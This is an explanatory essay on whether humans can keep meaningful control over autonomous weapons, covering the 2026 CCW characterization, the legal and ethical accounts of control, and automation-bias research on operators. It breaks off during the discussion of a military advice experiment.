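# Human control over autonomous weapons: whether it can be achieved, and how far outcomes can be predicted once direct control is lost

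## What is an autonomous weapon, and how can direct control over it be lost?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. A drone, a gun on a warship and a mine on the seabed can all qualify, and some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, often to defend ships and bases. Drones that recognise objects with an on-board computer have since appeared in the war in Ukraine. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Much of the wider debate is about whether people can keep real control over these weapons, and how far anyone can predict their effects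 when nobody can intervene.

### Functions and target profiles

Identifying an object means classifying what the sensors detect, for instance as a tank or a radar. Selecting means choosing one such object to attack, and engaging means using force against it. Armed forces call the whole sequence, from detection to attack, the kill chain. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, described how the US military automated parts of that chain over time: finding and tracking possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition in the final stage of its flight. A weapon can have most of these functions and still leave the choice of target to a person.

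Diplomats have disagreed about which verbs the definition should include. A 2025 draft used only "select" and "engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks, lists the omission of "identify" among the most debated issues of that September's session. The chair of the talks later restored the word. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, he explained that a number of delegations regard identification and selection as separate phases of targeting. Because a weapon must perform all three functions to meet the definition, each added verb narrows the category a little. If a person identifies the objects and the machine only selects among them, the weapon doesn't meet the definition.

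An autonomous weapon selects targets by comparison rather than judgement. Its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or speed, and its software checks the measurements against a stored pattern, the target profile, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains. The British campaign organisation Article 36 described the profile in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) as "the proxy data taken to indicate a target". The weapon responds to this data, so anything that produces the same data will draw the same response. A profile built on the heat and outline of a tank may also fit a bulldozer, which is why Article 36 wanted weapon reviewers to ask what other objects, and which persons, could fall within it.

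Suppose a crew releases a weapon to search 20 square kilometres of valley for one hour and attack objects that match a tank profile (the figures are illustrative). The crew knows what kind of target the weapon will attack, but may not know which tank, or where or when. The Turkish news outlet Anews makes the same point in its description of these weapons. There may be no tank in the valley when the crew releases the weapon. A soldier who fires at a target in view decides to attack and chooses the target in one act. Here, the crew decides to attack first and the weapon selects the target later, and the surroundings can change in between.

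### The characterization of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that deals with autonomous weapons, adopted by consensus a report with a common description of them. The text is non-binding, and in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* a campaigner complained that late changes had diluted it. Paragraph 25, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers one or more weapons combined with technical components, all "operating together", if the whole is "capable" of identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it, and of causing loss of life, without an operator intervening.

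Before the adoption, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record how the Group understood the paragraph. The United Nations transcript of his statement is machine-made and unofficial, so its wording may not be exact. He mainly said that the characterization depends on what a system is capable of. The Group had considered proposals to use a weapon's purpose or primary function instead, but had not adopted them. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode falls under the characterization even while its crew operates it manually. The words about loss of life also depend on "capable", so a weapon built to destroy radars would still be covered if it could also kill the people who operate them.

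Describing an autonomous weapon by its capability makes sense because a crew can change its mode with a switch, and jamming can change it without one. A description based on how people are using the weapon would keep going out of date. In den Bosch told a later meeting that the description was meant to withstand the test of time, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript.

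The drawback is that the definition becomes broader. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which, on Sari's account, covered only the parts a weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that feeds data to a missile battery was excluded, since the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors and launchers, one node may find a candidate target, another may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari's reading seems closer to the words, and it matters for control because a weapon is harder to supervise when nobody can list its parts beforehand.

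The chair also distinguished two ways of telling a weapon what to attack. People may choose a group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation they have found, or they may give the weapon a category and let it determine which objects in that category to attack. A weapon that works the second way still falls within the characterization, however carefully people have defined the category. A weapon that can attack only a group chosen by people resembles what the United States calls semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes the US definition, which requires targets or specific groups "that have been selected by a human operator".

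Six tanks that a scout has spotted in a wood are such a group, while "any tank in this valley" is a class. The distinction is less clear in the field, because the scout's choice determines what the weapon hits only as long as the group stays recognisable. By the time the weapon arrives, two of the six tanks may have driven off and a civilian recovery truck may have pulled in. The software still has to match what its sensors detect with what the scout saw, probably by using a target profile.

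### Familiar weapons on the scale

Soldiers and diplomats often classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of detection, decision and attack. When a person is in the loop, they must approve each attack. When a person is on the loop, they watch the weapon and can override it. When people are off the loop (many writers say "out of the loop"), nobody can guide or override the weapon after launch. According to Outlook India, these are not universally agreed legal classes. They also conflate who picks the target with whether anyone can still stop the attack. For example, an operator picks the target of a "fire and forget" missile, so the missile is not autonomous, but it may be impossible to call back after launch.

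A remotely piloted drone is under direct human control. Its pilot sees the target through a camera and decides whether to fire, even if software steadies the aircraft and draws boxes around vehicles on the screen.

A landmine is at the other end of the range. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that a footstep sets it off (Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*). Its target profile is a weight on a plate. It is less clear that a pressure plate "identifies" or "selects" anything in the sense of the 2026 text. An encapsulated torpedo mine, which waits underwater and releases a torpedo at a passing vessel, fits that text's three verbs better.

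A warship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, falls between these extremes. In automatic mode, its radar detects and tracks an incoming missile and the gun fires by itself, while sailors "on the loop" watch and can stop it. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that such stationary defences had met little opposition and suggested examining why.

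"Loitering munition" is a less helpful label because it doesn't indicate whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. It means a weapon that circles over an area until there is something to attack. With many models, an operator watches the video and marks a target. UNIDIR pointed out that the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars over a wide area, needs no human approval of the specific target.

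A drone that finishes its attack alone is the hardest to classify. Typically a pilot flies it by video and marks a vehicle, and software then steers the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the link. The drone is not fully autonomous, because a person selected the target and the software only engages it. But if the lock slips from the marked truck to the bus behind it, the software has in effect selected a new target.

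In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. Two accounts, both drawing on the same New York Times investigation, differ on how much the operators chose. According to Outlook India, they directed the drone towards the station, and software chose the object to hit there, apparently propane tanks. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), they programmed it to fly towards "the area", and it could operate without the parts for remote piloting. The machine chose the target if people chose only the area, but little more than an aim point if they chose the station. The evidence comes from wreckage that Ukrainian commanders, experts and investigators examined. A recovered computer is better evidence that a drone was able to select a target than of what happened on the day.

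### Four ways of losing direct control

Direct control is a person's ability to approve, correct or stop a particular attack while it is under way. Who notices the loss of control, and when, depends a good deal on how it was lost.

Some weapons are designed to operate without direct control. An ordinary landmine has no radio to receive commands, and nobody confirms which radar a Harpy will attack. The people who lay or launch such a weapon know this beforehand, so they can at least plan for it, for example by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates.

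Direct control can also be lost because events move too fast for a person to intervene. As an illustration, suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes into view 6 kilometres from a ship, so that it arrives in 20 seconds. If a sailor needs 8 seconds to judge whether a track is hostile or a friendly aircraft, they have time to judge one track and press the stop button. But they would need 40 seconds to judge five tracks, and a missile three times as fast would arrive in less than 7 seconds. In both cases the stop button still works and the sailor is still formally on the loop, but they don't have time to judge every track.

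Communications can fail because of enemy jamming, hills or water that block the signal, or too great a distance. The weapon then does what its designers programmed it to do without contact. It may return home, in which case the user loses the attack, or it may continue searching and attacking, in which case a person who was on the loop can no longer intervene and may not have expected this. Armed forces want autonomy partly because communications can fail, and UNIDIR noted its military appeal where communication with a weapon is impossible or jammed.

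Lastly, an operator may have a working link and enough time but not really check the machine's output. People tend to accept such output without adequate scrutiny, or to miss what the machine fails to report, which researchers call automation bias. In an AFP article carried by Gulf News, De Roucy-Rochegonde asked what supervision would stop the operator from being a "rubber stamp" for the machine's recommendations. A person formally approves each strike in these cases, so control can be lost this way even with weapons that nobody would class as autonomous. This loss is also the easiest to overlook, because each strike will have a recorded approval.

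A malfunction can add to any of these. A navigation fault may take a weapon outside the area its users chose. A weapon may receive a stop command and fail to respond, or a sensor error may show a false track to an operator who was already inclined to trust the display. The failures also combine. Ten seconds of jamming that would be a nuisance during a slow search is decisive during a missile attack.

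### What the law of war asks of an attacker

Control matters legally because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to make judgements about particular circumstances. Three of its rules are most relevant here.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. They may attack a tank, but not a farmer's tractor that gives off similar heat.
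- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not go ahead if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. One supply truck is a lawful target, but destroying it in the middle of a crowded market would very likely break the rule.
- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must take feasible steps to spare civilians, both in planning and while the attack is under way. If workers leave a weapons depot at six and nothing is lost by waiting, the commander should strike after six, and should call the strike off if a school bus stops at the gate.

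A target profile can help with distinction, since sensors can measure differences between tanks and tractors. It helps far less with proportionality, because the value of destroying a truck on a given day depends on the commander's plans and the harm depends on who is nearby, and the profile covers neither. The duty to call off an attack is even harder to meet after launch, because somebody must be able to find out about a new risk to civilians, such as a bus near the target, and act on it. Losing direct control does not in itself make an attack unlawful, but people must make more of these judgements earlier and with less information.

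### The phrase "meaningful human control"

In 2010 a group of experts meeting in Berlin warned of a loss of human control over lethal force, and in 2012 the US Department of Defense used "human control" in its directive on autonomy in weapons. The organisation Article 36 extended this to "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a commentary on British policy towards autonomous weapons. The organisation is named after the article of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, that obliges states to review new weapons.

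According to UNIDIR, Article 36 explicitly called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on without "over individual attacks". Some people came to apply it to weapon systems as a whole, and others to their critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets. An armed force could then claim control over a weapon system because it had designed and tested the weapon well, even if nobody had any say over a given attack.

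"Meaningful" was also vague from the start, partly on purpose. By 2017 Article 36 was calling the term a "placeholder" for the recognition that some human control is necessary and that its parameters need working out. It accepted that "sufficient" or "adequate" might also serve, but thought "sufficient" suggested a bare minimum, while "meaningful" arguably brought in concerns about human dignity. It did not demand absolute control, since users of ordinary weapons are often unsure exactly what will happen when they fire. The term left open how much influence a person must have, and over what.

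## What would make human control meaningful?

Almost everyone who writes about meaningful human control agrees that a person does not have it if they sit in a room and press a button to fire a weapon whenever a lamp lights up. The person fires every shot but has no idea what the weapon will hit or why. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) use this example in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* to show what the word "meaningful" excludes. At the other extreme, they place a soldier who kills an enemy with a sword or bare hands.

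Most weapons lie in between, and the accounts disagree about them. An example with illustrative figures will help to compare the accounts. An enemy air-defence battery is operating somewhere in a square of farmland 5 kilometres on each side. A commander releases a loitering munition over the square for 30 minutes. It searches for the emissions of one type of radar, which the battery carries on a truck with a crew of three, and dives on the first source that fits the target profile. It has one warhead and no link back to the commander. There is a clinic in the north of the square. A recent photograph shows no trucks near the clinic, but a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can cross the square in under eight minutes.

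### Knowing enough before the attack

Horowitz and Scharre built their account partly on weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. Sensors and computers supply all the information, and a computer then steers the missile. They still regard the pilot as in control, because the pilot considers the readings together with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether to fire. From such cases they draw three components:

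- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

The list doesn't include an ability to call off the attack. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics and other experts, proposed that a commander needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of stopping the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody could recall a thrown rock, and that commanders have fought without a perfect view of the target since the invention of the catapult. They argue that a standard hardly any weapon in history meets is little help in identifying what is new about autonomy.

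This argument works well against a general duty to keep an abort switch, but less well for a weapon that searches for its target. A rock lands within seconds near where the thrower aimed, but by the time the munition dives, the commander's photograph of the clinic may be half an hour old, and the commander has never seen the truck it dives on. The three components could still apply to the munition, provided the commander knows enough about the square to judge beforehand that an attack anywhere in it would be lawful. But this extends their reasoning, since people choose the target in most of their examples.

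Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that people have more control over a technology if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, and if users have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the surroundings. They add that someone must be able to act and intervene in time, and that someone must be accountable for the result. They wrote the paper as a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, and Moyes led Article 36, the organisation that had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control".

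The munition may well meet the requirements for technology and information at launch, but the requirement for intervention is harder to meet. Roff and Moyes allow that another system may intervene instead of a person, so a timer that ends the search after 30 minutes might count. But that timer would not protect the clinic if the truck parked beside it after 12 minutes.

Roff and Moyes also argue that people must make these judgements for each attack, at the tactical level, rather than once for a whole operation. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They worry that autonomy will broaden what counts as an "attack". If a single attack could last for days and cover a province, a commander could claim to have obeyed the law after one judgement based on almost no information. So they hold that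 an autonomous weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human order. The radar munition seems to meet this requirement if it carries one warhead but might not if it carries six, though they concede that the law doesn't specify how close together, in space or time, the targets of one attack must be.

### Weapons that respond to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look instead at how a weapon's behaviour relates to people's reasons. They start from a 1998 theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for their actions if they have "guidance control" over them, even if prior causes can explain everything they do. Guidance control has two parts.

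The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, which means that in a fairly wide range of circumstances, a person with a strong reason to act otherwise would recognise it and act on it. A man with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help, accept that he ought to go out, and find it almost impossible. His phobia counts as an excuse because it makes him too unresponsive to a reason he accepts.

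The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by recognising that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but through a process that somebody else put there.

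Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which people act, and rework both parts accordingly. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. The system would have to register children at the target if, and only if, they were there, and then change its behaviour as its users' reasons require.

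A good record is therefore not enough to meet the tracking condition. In one example, image software told wolves from huskies without fail, but it was reacting to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The condition does not require perfection either, since people may have to set a reasonable threshold for a given purpose. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a 2022 paper, treats tracking as a matter of degree.

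Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the programmers know that the radar munition confuses certain emitters but assume that checking for these is the commander's job. The commander accepts responsibility but has had too little training and overestimates the weapon. No one meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though no one meant any harm.

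People can satisfy tracing before launch, just as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink, but doing so is still demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including its ability to comply with the law in that place, the enemy's chances of tampering with it, and whether anyone could switch it off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because an official procedure tells them to.

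The munition does not meet the tracking condition over the farmland. The commander wants to destroy the battery, but not if the truck is beside the clinic, and the munition behaves the same way wherever the truck is. It could meet the condition over an empty desert, where the commander would have no such reason to hold back. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can secure control by arranging the surroundings, as a city might by giving automated cars their own lanes.

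They say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon responds to that commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. Oddly, this means that a commander who doesn't care about the clinic has meaningful control over the radar munition, while a conscientious one with the same munition does not. They accept that control doesn't guarantee good conduct. Their account is quite sensible for assigning blame, but awkward as a standard for deciding which weapons to permit.

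Wood (2026) objects that tracking is too strict. His thermostat keeps his office at the temperature he likes. A colleague visits whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous, and the thermostat does not adjust. Wood says he still controls the thermostat and is at fault for forgetting to change the setting. He also defends even weapons that nobody can override after launch, if people have set suitable limits beforehand. The thermostat example is convincing about reasons the user could have known in time, but less so about the truck, which moves after launch, when no one can change the weapon's settings.

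### The responsibility gap

The accounts differ partly because their authors want control for different purposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 paper, groups the objections to autonomous weapons under responsibility, dignity and compliance with the law. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give the human a role corresponding to each objection. As "accountability attractor", a person secures the conditions for criminal responsibility. As "moral agency enactor", a person ensures that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. As "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them.

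Suppose the munition dives on a civilian weather radar and kills two technicians. The commander followed the procedures, the programmers met the specification, and the testers had never encountered that model of radar. It seems unfair to blame any of them, yet people built and launched the weapon that killed the technicians. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow brought it into the debate on weapons in 2007. Horowitz and Scharre cite the real example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots.

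Criminal responsibility is difficult to establish because a conviction requires intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that everyone in the chain could plead that their role was limited, that the weapon was complex, or that it was impossible to test it for every battlefield.

One reply is that responsibility attaches to the act of launching the weapon. Susanne Burri, whose argument Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, says that a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where they can establish that the harm it inflicts will be morally permissible. A commander who launches one where they cannot establish this is responsible for what follows. Johannes Himmelreich adds that control over a probability can be enough. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not come about in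 those situations without the order. The outcome can itself include a probability, such as "the battery is destroyed, with at most a 1 in 50 chance of a wrong engagement".

Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that everything then depends on how confident the commander is that the actual battlefield resembles the one he or she has in mind. The commander should be less confident when the surroundings are cluttered, several machines interact, or the enemy can move a radar next to a school.

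Some writers would instead require the state to pay for all harm to civilians, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject this as a substitute for punishing individuals, because compensation repairs a loss without declaring the act wrong. Roff and Moyes would treat the weapon as a tool and use or refine existing rules on command. They mention Roff's comparison with the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. Nobody blames the animal, but a handler who fails to train and care for it may be guilty of dereliction of duty.

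The replies work fairly well when the risk is known. If trials in similar terrain show that 1 dive in 50 hits the wrong emitter, a commander who launches has accepted that risk and can answer for it. If nobody has estimated the risk, the commander is still morally answerable for launching without an estimate. Criminal liability is harder to establish because, according to Roff and Moyes, international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness during hostilities. The moral gap may therefore be smaller than the legal one. The remedy for both is mostly knowledge, training and clear duties before launch, and a stop button helps only if it gives someone a real opportunity to prevent the harm.

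### Dignity

People who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity would object even if the weapons never made a mistake, because they believe a human should make any decision to kill someone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that the Holy See is among those who regard the use of such weapons as wrong in itself.

Sparrow's version of the argument builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He says that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of the people we fight, and that a decision to kill them must be compatible with this. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody has decided whether this particular person should live or die, and Sparrow finds that absence of human intention deeply disrespectful. Burri disagrees. She argues that a machine attacking an enemy combatant isn't being disrespectful, just as a lion hunting its prey isn't being inconsiderate. Amoroso and Tamburrini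 respond that she reduces the decision to kill to a check that the target is legitimate. A soldier can find that an enemy is a lawful target and still choose not to shoot.

It is hard to say why the argument doesn't also condemn much of ordinary warfare. Gunners who shell a map square don't consider the individuals in it. They have decided to kill whoever is there, but the commander with the radar munition has likewise decided to kill whoever is operating that type of radar in the square. Killing people because of their location doesn't obviously show them more respect than killing them because of their equipment. The argument seems stronger against target profiles that describe human beings directly, such as "an adult carrying a rifle". Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves think that some limited forms of autonomous targeting are compatible with dignity.

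### Lawful conduct

The argument from lawful conduct is that an autonomous weapon may attack people or objects that the law protects, and that a human could prevent some of these attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which researchers tricked image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a human would be unlikely to make. Even if a weapon matched or outperformed soldiers on average, they argue, a person might still prevent a disaster on a particular occasion, because people and machines make different mistakes. Whether operators catch such mistakes in practice is an empirical question.

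The roboticist Ronald Arkin has used the same concern to argue for autonomy. Soldiers have a poor record of obeying the law of war, and he suggested machines might do better because they feel no fear or anger and their designers could program them to hold fire when in doubt. He acknowledged "daunting problems", especially in getting machines to tell targets apart.

This disagreement shows that the argument from lawful conduct depends on facts that may change. If a weapon caused fewer wrong engagements without an operator than with one, the argument would favour removing the operator. Some people want meaningful human control to be a new rule, on a par with distinction and proportionality. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem that rule would solve if a weapon could already satisfy all the existing ones. The answers would have to come mainly from arguments about responsibility or dignity.

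If the force that owns the radar munition could make only one improvement, the best choice would depend on what human control is meant to protect. A thorough training course would do most for responsibility, because the commander would then understand the risk they are accepting. Better recognition software would do most for lawful conduct. Neither would satisfy someone who cares about dignity, because they would want a person to confirm each truck over a communications link before the munition dives. The link might also reduce wrong engagements if that person is good at the job.

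### Different verdicts on one munition

Amoroso and Tamburrini are the strictest about the munition. They use five levels of control, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
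5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

They treat the first two levels as the default, allow the third and fourth as exceptions for certain weapons and uses, and consider the fifth, which includes the radar munition, incompatible with meaningful human control. Limits on area and time could change that only if they were so tight that the choice of target could reliably be attributed to a person.

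They give two examples of how strict the standard is. Missiles fired together at one particular line of tanks meet it, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The British Brimstone missile fails it when used in a mode that searches a box drawn by the operator, because the weapon appears to choose the target inside the box. Brimstone can't loiter, so its operator must already be convinced that there is a valid target in the box. A munition that searches for half an hour is further from the standard.

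None of the four texts discusses this exact munition, though Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a similar weapon, the radar-hunting Harpy. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from what the texts require, and they assume that the munition works as designed and the commander is properly trained.

| Account | Over empty desert | Over the farmland with the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | Controlled if the commander can judge beforehand that an attack anywhere in the square would be lawful |
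| Roff and Moyes | Probably controlled, as a single attack | Doubtful, because the information may go out of date and nobody can intervene |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled, if the commander also accepts responsibility | Not controlled, because the munition can't respond to the clinic |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not controlled | Not controlled |

In the desert, the munition would probably be acceptable under three of the accounts, because the commander can foresee everything that matters. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject it, even though a wrong engagement is unlikely, because they require human approval for targets with people inside, so that someone can check whether the crew is wounded or surrendering. Dignity also matters more in their account than in the other three, and using the munition in an empty landscape doesn't remove that concern.

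For a weapon used over farmland, the main disagreement is about when a person has to exercise judgement. Asaro insists on a human decision close in time to each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda holds that a commander who has followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, can remain in control with no one involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require closeness in space or time, but they don't accept that existing procedures are enough. Their middle position seems right about responsibility. It is weaker on lawful conduct, because even an excellent procedure can't take account of a truck that moves after launch.

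### Is the concept too vague to guide anyone?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, meaningful human control risks being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". The term would just shift the debate to what "meaningful" means, and it could give the impression that states had solved a problem when they had not.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is ambiguous as well as vague. "Meaningful" usually describes the control, but it can also describe the human, in which case the issue is who has the right abilities and training. It can also refer to the things in life that are meaningful enough for people to keep under their own control, which is close to the argument from dignity. The "human" could be the operator, the designer, the government that permits the weapon or the people it affects. "Human" can also describe a style of control, so a machine that responded to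 reasons as a person would might qualify even if nobody was involved in the particular decision. "Control" may be over the data that trained the software, over where people use the weapon, or over the final strike.

A rule can resolve this kind of ambiguity fairly easily by stating who must have control, and over what, as Article 36 did when it asked for control over individual attacks. Vagueness about how much control is enough is harder to remove. Roff and Moyes accept that where to draw the line is partly a political choice. The law of war manages with words like "excessive" and "feasible", though unlike "meaningful", these have decades of practice behind them. Political interests are also an obstacle. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports that the United States and some other influential countries fear the phrase could invite scrutiny of their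 existing military arrangements.

The usual defence is that the right amount of control depends on the context. Sailors supervising a gun that shoots down missiles at sea need less say over each shot than soldiers clearing a house. Diplomats in Geneva have adopted this idea in their wording. According to Wood, they replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too politicised.

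The defence is correct, but it makes the standard easy to abuse. Any armed force can describe its own context so that whatever control it has counts as appropriate. Horowitz and Scharre's method is open to this problem too, because it requires a definition to fit weapons that armed forces now use without controversy. If search munitions like the one over the farmland became common, they might pass under this method simply because they were common.

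Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this by writing the context into rules. Each rule sets the level of control according to what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. If a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells, in sufficiently structured surroundings, a person must supervise it and be able to override it. The default for weapons without an agreed rule is that a person must choose the target. States would still argue about what counts as "sufficiently structured". But a government that wanted to use the radar munition would have to propose an exception and justify it to other states, rather than simply announce that its control was appropriate in the context.

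## Can an operator judge a weapon's choices well enough to correct them?

A rule that a person must approve each attack, or watch the weapon and stop it when it errs, assumes that the person will notice when it picks the wrong target. Research on pilots, drivers and radar crews suggests that people often miss a machine's errors. How often depends a good deal on who they are and how they work.

### What a real check needs

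Suppose software labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher and an operator must decide whether to approve a strike. To judge that choice, she needs information that the software didn't produce, such as a scout's report or video from another angle. If she has only the label and the image behind it, she may well repeat the software's mistake, because a timber lorry that looks like a launcher from above will look like one to her too. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, argue that operators without alternative information find it increasingly hard to doubt the output of a "black box".

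She also needs to know how the software tends to fail. If she knows it confuses launchers with timber lorries, she can look for logs. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, want a treaty to require training on the limits of autonomous targeting. They would also require designers to give operators enough understandable information about how the machine processes its data, and an account of why it proposes a particular action. Such an account helps the operator understand the machine, but it can't replace other evidence, because if the software has misread the image, its explanation will start from the same misreading.

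How much time she needs depends on what she has to check. She may recognise logs at a glance, but it takes longer to find out whether a friendly unit has parked its own launcher there. (Speed, and the number of weapons one person must supervise, can make even the glance impossible.)

Finally, the operator needs the authority to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If she must justify every refusal in writing but can approve with one click, she will probably approve the doubtful cases. She should also be free to refuse when she is unsure, since she will rarely be able to prove that the machine is wrong.

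### How monitoring weakens the check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

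Operators also lose skill when they stop classifying radar tracks by hand and only watch a computer do it. The operator is most likely to have to step in on unusual tracks, which are the hardest for someone out of practice. Bainbridge pointed out that if designers chose the computer because it can weigh more data than a person, and do so faster, then the person can't properly check its decisions in real time. They can only judge whether the result looks plausible.

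A milder version of this happens to drivers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. McNeill knew the product well and knew he was supposed to be watching the road.

Automation bias can cause errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows the machine's wrong advice. More time to decide doesn't necessarily prevent either. The British Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because it relied on a faulty accounting system. The people who trusted the system had years to question it and substantial evidence against it.

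Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper, cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reviewed the research in 2016, reported that people also made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Some of this reliance is reasonable. Someone who has checked 500 correct classifications has learned that checking rarely finds a mistake, and will still be relying on that lesson when a classification is wrong.

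People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who distrusts everything is no more useful than one who trusts everything, so a study of oversight has to count both kinds of error.

### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment with a military task. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults, none of them soldiers, in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or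 a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But these rates don't measure how often people were wrong to change their answers. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

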